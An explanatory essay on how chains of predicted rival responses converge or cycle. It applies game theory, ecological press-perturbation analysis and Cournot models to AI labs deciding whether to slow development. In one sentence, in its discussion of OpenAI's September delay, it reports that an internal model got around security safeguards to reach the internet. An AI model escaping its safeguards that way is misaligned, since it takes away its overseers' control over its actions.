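# Iterated reasoning about rivals' responses and whether it converges or cycles

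## Chains of predicted responses and what can flip in them

When the result of a decision depends on how rivals respond, people tend to argue in chains, such as "if we do this, they will do that, and then we will have to do something else." Such chains appear in arms control, in price wars and, in 2026, in disputes about how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence. Each new link often seems to overturn the previous link's conclusion. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show where the responses settle in some chains and that they never settle in others.

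Suppose an AI lab is considering slowing down because it thinks fast progress is dangerous. At first, slowing looks good. But a rival lab would fill the gap by winning the customers and training the next model anyway, so slowing looks useless or worse. Once the first lab saw the rival pull ahead, however, it would speed up again. The rival can predict this, and may conclude that it would gain little from filling a gap that will soon close. Slowing then looks harmless, and perhaps good after all.

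People have argued most of these links in print. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model until at least January. OpenAI had delayed training of its own in September, and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In the essay that carried the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, drew a longer chain from the same worry about China: pause research and development now to signal seriousness to China, try hard to negotiate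 an international slowdown, and only if that fails and China seems set on racing regardless, resume as slowly as possible without losing. Both writers think China might keep racing, but they disagree about what to do first.

In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called arguments of this shape deliberation ladders. A deliberation ladder is a sequence of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that point in opposing directions. A crucial consideration is one that would overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach about where to direct our efforts. More loosely, each consideration in the sequence reverses or reopens the verdict before it. Bostrom's worry, which applies to the lab's chain as much as to any other, is that people usually stop because they have run out of ideas. That is no evidence that there are no further considerations,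 so it is unclear how much to trust the last verdict.

### Two labs and a sum

A small model helps to keep track of what changes along the chain. Lab A chooses a pace x and lab B chooses a pace y, where pace means how fast a lab's AI capabilities advance. Risk is the sum:

R = x + y

Both labs start at a pace of 5, so R = 10. Lab A then cuts its pace to 4. If B does nothing, R falls to 9. The dispute is about where R ends up once B has responded to A and A has responded to B.

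The sum reflects a point in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers together. But it treats a unit of pace as equally dangerous in either lab, while Anthropic's argument against pausing alone relies on the opposite assumption. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If B's progress is twice as dangerous as A's, then R = x + 2y, and B needs to add only half a unit to cancel a one-unit cut by A, compared with a full unit under the plain sum.

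It is also unclear what counts as one unit. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its own forecasting model to estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay a little. Even so, a six-week delay may cut x very little, and a rival who reacts to the announcement may react as if the risk had changed much more than it has.

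### Three reversals that are easy to confuse

As the chain grows, the rival's predicted action can reverse, and so can the action one's own side should take next and the sign of the first move. The sign is whether the move makes the outcome one cares about better or worse on balance, regardless of how much. Here that outcome is R, and the sign is good if R ends below 10.

Suppose that B makes up half of whatever pace A gives up. Suppose also that A, which wants low risk but does not want to fall far behind, adds half a unit to its new pace of 4 for every unit by which B exceeds 5. (Each of these halves is a response slope, the amount by which one lab changes its pace when the other changes by one unit.) Letting the labs respond in turn gives these numbers, rounded to two decimals:

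| Step | x | y | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A cuts its pace | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| B fills half the gap | 4 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| A speeds up again | 4.25 | 5.5 | 9.75 |
| B eases off | 4.25 | 5.38 | 9.63 |
| A eases off | 4.19 | 5.38 | 9.56 |
| B speeds up again | 4.19 | 5.41 | 9.59 |

R stays below 10 in every row after the first, and because each adjustment is half the size of the one before, no later step can bring it back to 10. A's cut therefore lowers risk at every step, though by less than a full unit. Someone who heard only the forecasts and the advice would think that the case for slowing kept collapsing and recovering, because the forecast for B goes up, then down, then up, while the advice to A goes down, then up, then down.

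That result depends on the sizes of the responses. If B answered the cut by adding one and a half units, R would rise to 10.5 and the sign would flip at the first response. "They will fill the gap" fits both cases, so a chain described only in words often fails to settle the question.

The sign can also flip even if both labs behave exactly as everyone predicted. For example, according to Anthropic's policy, a responsible developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. If that research protects everyone, the formula for R needs another term, and the same x and y produce a different risk.

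The size of the first move can also matter. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed calls for labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a programme that the blogger Scott Alexander had criticised under the acronym SURA. Mowshowitz granted that carrying it out in full would hurt humanity's chances in a world that never agrees on a global pause. He thought it was not obvious whether small steps in that direction would help or hurt, but he expected reasonable versions to help. People can therefore agree about the effect of a complete stop and still disagree about the effect of a one-unit cut.

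Some reversals happen because someone substitutes a different first move without noticing. In a dialogue from Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent of a pause objects that China would "train faster than ever" while the United States stood still. The supporter replies that China would slow down too under the proposed pause. The opponent's forecast may be right about a unilateral pause, but the supporter is proposing a mutual one. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a different first move, in which a lab pauses alone, moves staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. A lab that followed this plan might stop training and restart within months, but the recommendation would not have reversed, because the plan included the restart from the beginning.

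B might also not fill the gap. Amodei claims that rivals often copy safety practices once job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of them. He says this effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, though leading also accelerates the whole field. If B copied part of A's cut, R would fall below 9. But this is weak evidence that a rival would give up speed, because it is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence and it concerns safety practices that help with hiring.

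### Best responses and fixed points

At every link in its chain, the lab takes what one side does and finds the other side's best option. Game theorists call that option a best response. The table below simplifies the example so that each of the two labs can only go slow or fast. Each cell gives A's ranking of the outcome and then B's, with 4 for the best and 1 for the worst.

| | B slow | B fast |
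|---|---|---|
| **A slow** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Lab A would most like both labs to go slow, and its worst outcome is to go slow alone. Lab B prefers to go fast whatever A does. If the chain starts with A going slow, B's best response is to go fast, which it ranks 4, compared with 3 for going slow. A's best response to a fast rival is to go fast (2 beats 1). B's best response to a fast A is still to go fast (2 beats 1), so the chain stops there. Adding "but they would expect that" would still be true, but it would no longer change what either lab does.

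The cell where both go fast is a fixed point of the reasoning, because taking best responses to it gives the same cell. It is also the table's only Nash equilibrium. For two actors, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions (a\*, b\*) in which each action is a best response to the other. In his lecture slides *Level K Thinking*, the economist Mark Dean (2017) writes out "I think that they think" as a series of best responses, each to the one before, and points out that a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of the series. He also warns that the series does not always converge to one.

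A fixed point is not necessarily a good outcome. Both labs prefer the cell where they both go slow to the one where they end up. Each lab chooses its best response by its own ranking of the outcomes, and that ranking need not favor low risk.

The table also shows why it matters whether a slowdown reflects a lasting change in what the lab wants. Suppose both labs are going fast and A slows down for a while without changing its ranking. By the steps above, A soon speeds up again, and its slowdown has no lasting effect on pace. In the example with x and y, the cut lasted because A had changed its policy. Whenever B held to 5, A now aimed at 4 instead of 5, which moved the resting point.

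### Moves, expectations and second thoughts

The chain "A slows, B speeds up, A speeds up" might record what two labs did over a year, describe what each lab's leadership expects before either does anything, or be an outside analyst's notes from one afternoon. It looks the same in all three cases, but different conclusions follow from each.

If the labs move in turn, every row of the table of paces happens and lasts for some time. Risk stays at 9 until B responds, and A gets the benefit of those weeks or months even if B later undoes part of it. The labs can also watch each other and learn. The order of their actions alone, however, is poor evidence that one lab was matching the other. OpenAI's delay in September came before Anthropic's, but OpenAI acted after one of its internal models got around security safeguards to reach the internet, and Amodei described Anthropic's delay as a proactive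 decision to hold itself to a higher standard.

When each side anticipates the other's responses, the intermediate rows never happen. Each side reasons through the chain and goes straight to wherever its reasoning ends, so neither spends any time at 9. A predicted response can therefore change behaviour without ever occurring. Anthropic's earlier policy had committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. The third version, first issued in February 2026, dropped that approach because of what might happen if one developer paused and others did not, a situation that the company says "has not yet arisen". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, makes the point more generally, stating that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

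Dean distinguishes two routes to an equilibrium. Players may learn their way to it through experience, or they may have to reason their way to it in a game they play only once. In the second case, much depends on how many steps of reasoning they actually take. In level-k models, which deal with this question, each player reasons one step further than the opponent they imagine facing.

An analyst can also change their mind repeatedly without either lab acting or expecting anything, and Bostrom's term "deliberation ladder" mainly describes this kind of reassessment. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term as crucial considerations that lead to "successive reassessments of the same cause or intervention". These considerations do not all have to be about rivals' responses. One may concern a rival's reaction, the next the value of safety research, and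 a third how the public will view a pause.

This limits how much game theory can help with a ladder. When labs respond to each other by a stable rule, an analyst can ask where repeating that rule leads. But a new consideration changes the rule or the formula for R, and no theorem about repeated best responses can show that an analyst will run out of new considerations. If every new rung is just another "but they would expect that", the analyst has added no new information about the world. The labs' rankings and response rules already determine what those rungs contain, so it is quicker to work out where the responses lead than to climb the rungs one at a time.

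## Adding up the responses to find the sign

When two labs respond to each other by stable rules, a few lines of algebra show where the responses lead. The algebra requires only the direction and strength of each lab's response.

### Complements, substitutes and slopes

Economists developed the vocabulary for this while studying competition between firms. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) introduced the terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a paper about firms whose actions in one market change their costs, and therefore their rivals' strategies, in another. When one firm plays more aggressively, for example by lowering its price or raising its output, it changes its rival's marginal profitability, which is the extra profit the rival would make by playing a little more aggressively itself. If that extra profit rises, the rival will want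 to play more aggressively too, and the firms' actions are strategic complements. If it falls, the rival will want to play less aggressively, and the actions are strategic substitutes.

The response slope measures the size of a firm's response as well as its direction. Suppose two firms sell the same product and choose how much to make, x and y. The price is a − x − y and each unit costs c, so the first firm's profit is x(a − c − x − y), which is highest at x = (a − c − y)/2. The firm cuts its output by half a unit for every unit its rival adds, so its slope is −1/2 and output is a strategic substitute. Firms that compete on price usually have positive slopes, because a rival's price cut makes it worth cutting one's own price.

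Whether a first move helps or hurts the player who makes it can depend on the sign of the slope of the rival's response. In standard models of trade policy, a government does best to subsidise its exporters if the firms' choices are substitutes, because foreign rivals then compete less aggressively. If the choices are complements, a subsidy would make foreign rivals compete harder, so the best policy is an export tax.

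For AI labs, a positive slope means a lab copies part of a rival's slowdown, and a negative slope means it speeds up to offset part of the slowdown. Two labs can have slopes of opposite signs, as in the earlier example, where B's was −0.5 and A's was +0.5.

### The total effect of a move

Let b₁ be lab A's slope and b₂ lab B's. Risk is now R = αx + βy, where α and β are the risk each unit of pace adds at labs A and B. Suppose lab A changes its policy so that, for any given pace of B's, its own pace changes by D. For a one-unit cut, D = −1.

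B responds to A's change by b₂D. A responds to that by b₁b₂D, B responds again by b₂ × b₁b₂D, and so on. Adding up each lab's changes gives:

Total change in x = D(1 + b₁b₂ + (b₁b₂)² + …)

Total change in y = b₂D(1 + b₁b₂ + (b₁b₂)² + …)

The sum in brackets is a geometric series, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by b₁b₂. If the absolute value of b₁b₂ is below 1, the terms shrink and the series converges to 1/(1 − b₁b₂). (If it is above 1, the responses keep growing.) Weighting the two changes by α and β gives the total effect on risk:

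Change in R = D(α + βb₂)/(1 − b₁b₂)

The series describes labs that take turns, but labs that anticipate each other make the same final changes. Those changes must satisfy both (change in x) = D + b₁ × (change in y) and (change in y) = b₂ × (change in x). Solving these equations gives the same formula as adding up the series.

The numerator, D(α + βb₂), is the effect of the first full round: A's first change and B's response to it. The denominator is positive whenever the series converges, so the total effect has the same sign as the first full round, and later rounds change only its size. This holds even when b₁b₂ is negative and the rounds alternate between raising and lowering risk, because each round is smaller than the one before and can't cancel it completely.

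A's own slope, b₁, appears only in the denominator. So with two labs and linear responses, the argument "but then we would have to speed up again" can bear on how much a slowdown achieves, but it can't show that the slowdown backfires. Every second step in the usual chain of reasoning is an argument of this kind.

A cut backfires only if B offsets more than α/β of it. If B copies any part of the cut, both labs end up slower and risk falls, whatever the values of α and β. In the earlier table, where α = β = 1, the formula gives −1 × (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.25) = −0.4, so R settles at 9.6.

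The numerator can also be exactly zero. In some standard models of price competition, when both firms' costs fall, they cut prices by enough to cancel the whole saving, so neither firm's profit changes.

### Seven flips and one answer

Suppose that α = β = 1 and that lab A cuts its pace by one unit. B's slope is −1.2, so B speeds up by more than A slows down. A's slope is −0.75, so when B pulls ahead, A becomes discouraged and slows down further. The table shows the running total of the change in R after each full round.

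| Full round | After A's change | After B's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| 2 | −0.7 | +0.38 |
| 3 | −0.43 | +0.54 |
| 4 | −0.19 | +0.69 |
| 5 | +0.03 | +0.82 |
| Limit | +2 | +2 |

Someone who works through the chain one step at a time reads the table row by row, from left to right. The cut first seems to lower risk, then its apparent effect changes sign seven times before staying positive. But every number in the right-hand column is positive, so it was already clear after B's first response that the cut raises risk.

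The left-hand column is misleading because each total includes A's latest change but not B's response to it, which is always in the opposite direction and 1.2 times as large. The size of this unanswered change shrinks by a tenth each round, from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 and so on. By the fifth round it is 0.66, too small to outweigh the +0.69 that has built up by then.

Thinking further ahead doesn't reliably help. An analyst who had the right sign after two steps would have the wrong one after seven.

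The half-round totals matter if the labs actually take turns and each stage lasts for a while. If every step takes equally long, average risk since the cut stays below the old level through the ninth step and rises above it at the tenth. With one step every three months, someone who cared only about the next two years would be right to favor the cut, even though it leaves risk permanently higher.

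### A third actor can overturn the first round

The full-round rule fails once a third actor joins. Suppose lab A speeds up by 1, lab B responds by slowing down by 0.5, and lab C responds to B's slowdown by speeding up by 0.4. A is the most careful and C the least, so R = 0.2A + B + 2C, where A, B and C are the labs' paces. The running total of the change in R is +0.2 after A's move, −0.3 after B's response and +0.5 after C's.

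C's response, the last in the chain, decides the sign of the total. C offset four fifths of B's cut. If C had offset only a fifth, it would have added 0.1 and the total would have been −0.1. The sign changes when C offsets three tenths, and an analyst who knew only about A and B couldn't tell whether C would offset more or less than that. A fourth lab that responded to C could reverse the sign again.

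Any number of actors fit into one formula if we put the slopes in a matrix, **B** (in bold, to keep it apart from lab B). The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which actor i changes its action when actor j changes by one unit. Let d be the list of first changes and z the list of total changes. Each actor's total change is its own first change plus its responses to everyone else, so z = d + **B**z, which gives:

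z = (I − **B**)⁻¹d = (I + **B** + **B**² + **B**³ + …)d

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The series converges if every eigenvalue of **B** is below 1 in absolute value, which generalizes the condition on b₁b₂. The change in risk is the sum of each actor's total change multiplied by its weight in R.

**B** contains the direct responses, **B**² the responses to responses, and so on, with each power covering paths of one length. With two labs, a path of two links always leads back to the lab where it started, so **B**² is I multiplied by b₁b₂, and later rounds repeat the first on a different scale. With three labs, a path of two links can lead from A through B to C, whose response was not part of the first round.

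### When signs are enough

Ecologists have worked on this problem for decades, because a food web is also a network of responses. If fishing reduces one species, its prey may multiply, which affects whatever the prey eats, and so on. Ecologists call a lasting change like this a press perturbation, which corresponds to D, a lasting change in policy.

In 1974 the ecologist Richard Levins proposed loop analysis, a method for predicting the effects of a press from signs alone. Ecologists often know which species eats which but can rarely measure how strongly one affects another. As Justus (2006) explains in *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling*, an analyst draws an arrow for each direct effect, marks it plus or minus, and traces the paths from the disturbed species to the one of interest. The sign of a path is the product of the signs along it. Justus concludes that the results are usually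 ambiguous, because some paths are positive and others negative, and the analyst can't tell from the signs which are stronger. Economists apply the same technique to markets and call it comparative statics.

Signs are enough if every path from the first move to R has the same sign. In *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, Giordano and Altafini (2017) identified a broader class of networks in which signs alone determine the direction of every member's total change, provided the network settles. The members of these networks divide into two camps, with only positive links within each camp and only negative links between them. If all labs are strategic complements, they form a single camp, so a cut by one slows them all and risk falls. If labs A and B are strategic substitutes, each forms its own camp. After A's cut, A certainly ends up slower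 and B faster, but R adds the two changes together, so its sign still depends on their sizes.

Knowing only a range for each link is sometimes enough to find the sign, and Giordano and Altafini also offer a test for such cases. In the three-lab example, let b be the size of B's cut and c the share of it that C makes up. The change in R is then 0.2 − b + 2bc. Suppose that b lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and c between 0.5 and 0.9. If we hold one of them fixed, the expression changes at a constant rate as the other varies, so its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of the ranges. The four combinations of end points give 0.2, 0.2, 0.44 and 0.76. All are positive, so A's speeding up raises risk anywhere within these ranges. But if c could be as low as 0.2, the change could be −0.22, and the ranges would no longer determine the sign.

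The number of combinations doubles with each additional uncertain slope. Two slopes need four calculations, while 25 need more than 33 million. A computer can do that many, but someone still has to supply a range for each slope.

### What ecologists found in food webs

In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis showed that when link strengths are uncertain, the direction of long-term responses and even which species respond most can be unpredictable. He argued that indirect effects are so common that we can't even assume that adding predators leaves fewer prey, as Attayde and Hansson (2001) recount in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*.

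Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, found that with about 25 pairwise interactions, this uncertainty overwhelms predictions unless the estimates of strength are very good. Eight labs and governments that all watched one another would form 28 pairs. Still, even poor estimates of strength gave better predictions on average than signs alone. So a rough estimate of how much of a gap a rival would fill may be more useful than being confident only that it would fill some.

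The sign of a response is easier to predict if a few links are much stronger than the rest. Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, simulated food webs of up to 60 species, basing the strength of each link on the species' body sizes. They then introduced errors of up to a factor of ten into the strengths and counted how many predicted responses kept the right sign. In earlier studies, including Yodzis's, the success rate had fallen to about 50%, no better than chance. In these webs it stayed above 50%, although only slightly in large webs with few connections.

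Iles and Novak traced the improvement to the many weak links. The strength of an indirect effect is the product of the strengths of the links along its path, so one weak link makes the whole path weak. Paths of five links or fewer determined the sign of more than 80% of the total effects. In the more complex webs, accurate knowledge of only the strongest 5% of links greatly improved predictions. Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013), in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, likewise concluded that ecologists need not measure every part of a food web equally well.

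If AI competition also has a few strong responses and many weak ones, an analyst could ignore most long chains and concentrate on the strong responses. But in the ecological models this pattern comes from body size and metabolism, and there is no comparable reason to expect it among labs and governments.

Data about past behavior may not be enough to determine the sign either. Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, used records from 110 laboratory ecosystems, each with three to five species of single-celled organisms that experimenters had counted daily for 19 days. For each ecosystem, they found 500 versions of a standard model that fitted the record about equally well. They then simulated a lasting reduction in one species and checked whether at least 85% of the versions predicted the same direction of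 response for each of the other species. The versions fell short of this threshold for 91% of the simulated disturbances. They also differed on which species competed and which preyed on which.

A model with five species had 35 unknown quantities and fewer than 20 observations per species, so many different answers could fit the data. The simulations ran for only three steps after the disturbance, so they don't show whether the versions would have agreed about where the species finally settled. But an analyst of AI labs also has only a short record of rivals' moves, which several different sets of slopes could explain.

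Deliberate experiments would give better information, but they are hard. Dambacher and colleagues (2003) point out that measuring all the links among n species takes n press experiments, with n measured responses in each. They found only two published cases in natural systems, one in an old field and the other on a university lawn. The equivalent for rival labs would be for each lab in turn to change its pace and hold it there while the others adjusted.

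One experiment suggests that totals may be easier to predict than their parts. Attayde and Hansson put three small perch into each of four plankton enclosures and compared these enclosures with four that had no fish. After two and four weeks, they could not say with 90% confidence whether the fish had helped or harmed most kinds of plankton. The direction became clearer when they grouped species together, and the total amount of phytoplankton grew faster with fish at both dates. An analyst who cares about R might also be able to predict it without knowing how every lab will respond, though four enclosures of each type is a small sample.

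### When the product of the slopes is near 1

In the example with seven flips, b₁b₂ = 0.9, so the denominator is 0.1 and every change ends up ten times as large as in the first round. A's pace falls by 10 in total and B's rises by 12. If both labs start at a pace of 5, as before, A's pace ends at −5, which is impossible.

In reality, A cannot fall below zero, so B would settle at 11 and R would rise from 10 to 11 instead of 12. The effect has the same sign but is half as large as the formula implies. *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar limit in ecological models. The calculated shift in a community grows without bound as the change in one interaction approaches a critical size. But a species goes extinct before that point unless all the species that respond move in the same direction.

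A limit on one lab's speed can reverse the sign. Suppose B doesn't have enough chips to go faster than 8. The first full round still takes R to 10.2, but once B reaches 8, it can't respond to A's further cuts, and the labs settle at 1.75 for A and 8 for B. R is then 9.75, so the initial cut lowers risk. If A's slope were −0.1, b₁b₂ would be only 0.12 and the labs would settle at about 3.86 and 6.36, so the limit would not matter. When the product is near 1, the responses move both labs far from their starting speeds, and slopes that were accurate at the start may be badly wrong at the new speeds.

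Ecologists disagree about how serious this problem is. Justus argues that, strictly speaking, the signs-only method holds only for infinitely small disturbances, so it doesn't cover any real one. Iles and Novak think the problem is less severe when predicting only the direction of a response, but they acknowledge nobody knows how small a disturbance has to be for the method to hold.

When b₁b₂ is near 1, small measurement errors also change the total effect a lot. If the true value is 0.85 instead of 0.9, the total is about seven times the first round's effect; if it is 0.95, the total is twenty times that effect. At 1.05 the denominator becomes negative, and the formula gives a 4-point fall in risk from the cut in the seven-flip example. That figure is meaningless because the series no longer converges, and the running totals at the end of each full round keep rising.

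## When repeated responses settle

The formula for the total effect of a move works only when the responses to it die away. Game theorists call this process best-reply dynamics, in which actors repeatedly switch to their best response to the others' latest actions. Someone who expects the process to "end in equilibrium" may mean that a fixed point exists, that there is only one, or that the actors reach it. These are separate claims, and the last is usually the hardest to establish.

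A fixed point often exists under weak assumptions. Suppose two labs can each choose any pace from 0 to 10, and a small change in one lab's pace never makes the other's best response jump. Take any pace for lab A, find lab B's best response, and then find A's best response to that. A starting pace of 0 leads to 0 or above, and a starting pace of 10 leads to 10 or below, so some pace in that range must lead back to itself. That pace is a fixed point, but this doesn't show whether labs that start elsewhere would move towards it. Economists faced the same problem when they studied prices across a whole economy. They settled whether an equilibrium exists, but Werning and Lorenzoni (2026) point out in *Tâtonnement and Price Setting in General Equilibrium* that the question of when it is stable has stayed largely open for over 150 years.

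### Responses that shrink every gap

In the example where B fills half of any gap and A adds half of any lead that B gains, each full round reduces A's distance from its resting point to a quarter of what it was. After three rounds, less than 2% of the original distance remains.

Shrinkage of this kind proves all three claims. If the process is run from two different starting points, and every full round cuts the distance between the two paths by at least some fixed percentage, the paths must draw together. Fixed points don't move, so two of them could never draw together, which means there can't be more than one. The steps along each path also shrink fast enough that the path has to settle, and it can only settle at a fixed point. Mathematicians call such a process a contraction.

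When several actors adjust at the same time, a simple test of whether their responses settle is to add up each actor's slopes towards the others, ignoring plus and minus signs. If every total is below 1, the largest gap between any actor and its resting point shrinks each round. A lab with five rivals and a slope of 0.15 towards each has a total of 0.75, so if no rival is more than one unit from its resting point, the lab's next pace will be at most 0.75 units from its own. With seven such rivals the total is 1.05 and the test fails, though the responses may still settle if some of them cancel out.

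Without shrinkage, repeated responses may fail to reach even a unique fixed point. *Learning in Markets* (2021) analyses a contest between two players of unequal ability, which has exactly one equilibrium. Near it, the weaker player eases off when the stronger one tries harder, while the stronger player tries harder when the weaker one does. Labs B and A have slopes with the same two signs. If the stronger player is r times as able as the weaker, the players' slopes are −(r − 1)/2r and (r − 1)/2, so their product is −(r − 1)²/4r. For r = 2 the product is −0.125 and the players settle quickly. The product reaches −1 when r is 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, and beyond that their efforts spiral away from the equilibrium.

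### Two firms settle, four do not

In 1960 the economist Theocharis showed that convergence can depend only on the number of rivals. He extended the earlier example of Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to make, to any number of firms adjusting at the same time. Demand is still a straight line and costs are still constant, so each firm still cuts its output by half a unit for every unit its rivals add.

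Suppose all n firms produce e units more than they would in equilibrium. Each firm's rivals then produce (n − 1)e too much in total, so the firm produces (n − 1)e/2 less than its equilibrium output in response. Each round therefore multiplies the shared deviation by −(n − 1)/2, which is −1/2 for two firms, −1 for three and −3/2 for four.

The table shows each firm's output when every firm starts four units above equilibrium. Each firm's best response is half the difference between 60 and its rivals' total output.

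| Round | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| 1 | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 20.25 | 19 | 30 |
| 5 | 19.88 | 11 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 20 | 15 | 12 |

With two firms, each firm's output converges to 20, while with three it alternates between 19 and 11 indefinitely. With four, the swings widen until the third round, when the formula gives −1.5 and every firm stops producing. Each then expects its rivals to keep producing nothing, so it produces 30, the output a monopolist would choose. Because all four do this at once, they all stop producing again in the next round. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with linear demand and no negative output, firms that adjust simultaneously always end up either in equilibrium or in a two-period cycle,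 even if their costs differ.

Each firm's response would make sense if it were the only one responding, but its rivals are filling the same gap. If one of four AI labs cut its pace by one unit, and each of the other three filled half the gap without allowing for the others, they would add one and a half units in total.

Only the deviation that the firms share is unstable. *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* (Puu, 2008) shows that differences between firms' outputs halve every round, however many firms there are, so their outputs become nearly equal and then overshoot the equilibrium together. Puu credits the argument to the economist Palander, who published it about 20 years before Theocharis.

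The threshold depends on the assumptions. If customers spend a fixed sum whatever the price, the borderline case is four firms instead of three. Puu also objects that constant costs let every firm grow without limit, so adding firms to the model means adding potentially huge ones. When he gave the firms capacity limits that shrink as the number of firms rises, the instability disappeared. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms use different decision rules, more competitors can widen the range of conditions under which the equilibrium is stable.

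Moving only part of the way to the best response each round also helps responses settle. If the four firms in the table moved halfway, they would multiply a shared deviation by −0.25 each round instead of −1.5, and would settle faster than the two firms that move all the way.

### The same firms taking turns

The four firms also settle if they adjust one at a time. The first firm drops from 16 to 6, as before. But the second firm now sees its rivals producing 38 instead of 48, so it drops only to 11. The third drops to 13.5 and the fourth to 14.75. After three turns each, the firms produce about 11.9, 11.3, 11.7 and 12.6, close to the equilibrium output of 12.

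Turn-taking works because every firm's improvement raises the same quantity:

P = 60Q − S − T

Here Q is total output, S is the sum of the firms' squared outputs, and T is the sum of the products of every pair of outputs. When one firm alone changes its output, P changes by exactly the same amount as that firm's profit. The first firm's cut turns a loss of 64 into a profit of 36, a gain of 100, and P rises from 1,280 to 1,380. Because each profitable move raises P, firms that move one at a time can't loop back. They move towards the equilibrium, where P reaches its maximum of 1,440. But if all four firms cut to 6 at once, P falls to 1,080. Each firm's cut would have paid off only if the others had stayed at 16.

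Monderer and Shapley (1996) developed the theory of potential games, in which a single quantity, the potential, rises whenever one player changes action to improve their own payoff. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) explains that players who take turns can't cycle in these games, because the potential would have to rise at every step around the loop and yet return to its original value. If each player has a finite number of actions, the process must end at a Nash equilibrium as long as everyone who can still gain gets a turn, though the order of moves can change the path it takes.

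In a game without a potential, the order in which players move can determine whether they reach an equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues give an example with three players, two actions each and a single equilibrium in which nobody randomises. From one starting point, players who move in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 cycle through the same four combinations of actions forever. If the next player to move is instead picked at random, they eventually reach the equilibrium. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2018) describes a game between two players, Row and Column, that has both a fixed point and a loop. From one starting position, they reach the fixed point in one step if Column moves first, but get caught in the loop if Row does.

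In an argument of the form "we do this, then they do that", the actors take turns. Two labs whose responses have constant slopes settle under the same condition whether they take turns or move together. With three or more labs, this turn-by-turn reasoning can converge even when the labs would overshoot if they set their plans in the same month without seeing each other's.

### Striking out actions that never pay

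Sometimes the actors can reach the fixed point by reasoning alone. An action is dominated if another action serves the actor better whatever the other actors do. The actors rule out every dominated action, then any that have become dominated now that the others have fewer options, and so on. If only one combination of actions is left, the game is dominance solvable.

We can solve the earlier game, in which two labs each go slow or fast, in two steps by striking out "slow" for lab B and then for lab A.

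Elimination takes more rounds with two Cournot firms. With the same numbers as before, neither should produce more than 30, the best response to a rival that produces nothing. Facing a rival that produces at most 30, neither should produce less than 15. That lowers the ceiling to 22.5, which raises the floor to 18.75, and the bounds keep narrowing towards 20. Best-reply dynamics also converge to 20, because a best response is never a dominated action. After both firms have moved once, neither is using an action eliminated in the first round, and after both have moved twice, neither is using one eliminated in the second.

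With three firms, the elimination stops almost at once. No firm should produce more than 30, but if its two rivals produce 30 each, it should produce nothing, so every output from 0 to 30 survives. The game still has only one equilibrium, and firms that take turns still reach it, but they can't work it out just by assuming that everyone is rational.

### Complements and the squeeze from both ends

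When actions are strategic complements, it's possible to bound where the process ends without knowing where it starts. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) proves this for a large class of games that includes a simple arms race. In that arms race, each country values its lead in weapons, but each extra unit of lead is worth less than the one before. If the rival arms, the lead shrinks, so another weapon becomes worth more.

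Suppose each country can hold between 0 and 10 units of arms, and its best response is 2 + y/3 when its rival holds y. If both start at 10 and repeatedly respond to each other, their holdings fall to 5.33, then 3.78, then 3.26. If both start at 0, their holdings rise to 2, then 2.67, then 2.89. Both sequences converge to 3.

The first step from the top can't go up. After that, each country faces a rival with fewer arms than before, so it wants fewer arms too, and every later step also goes down. Because the sequence only falls and can't go below zero, it has to settle, and in these games it settles at the highest equilibrium. By the same logic, the sequence from the bottom rises to the lowest equilibrium. A path that starts anywhere else stays between the two sequences, because a country's best response to an intermediate level of arms lies between its best responses to higher and lower levels.

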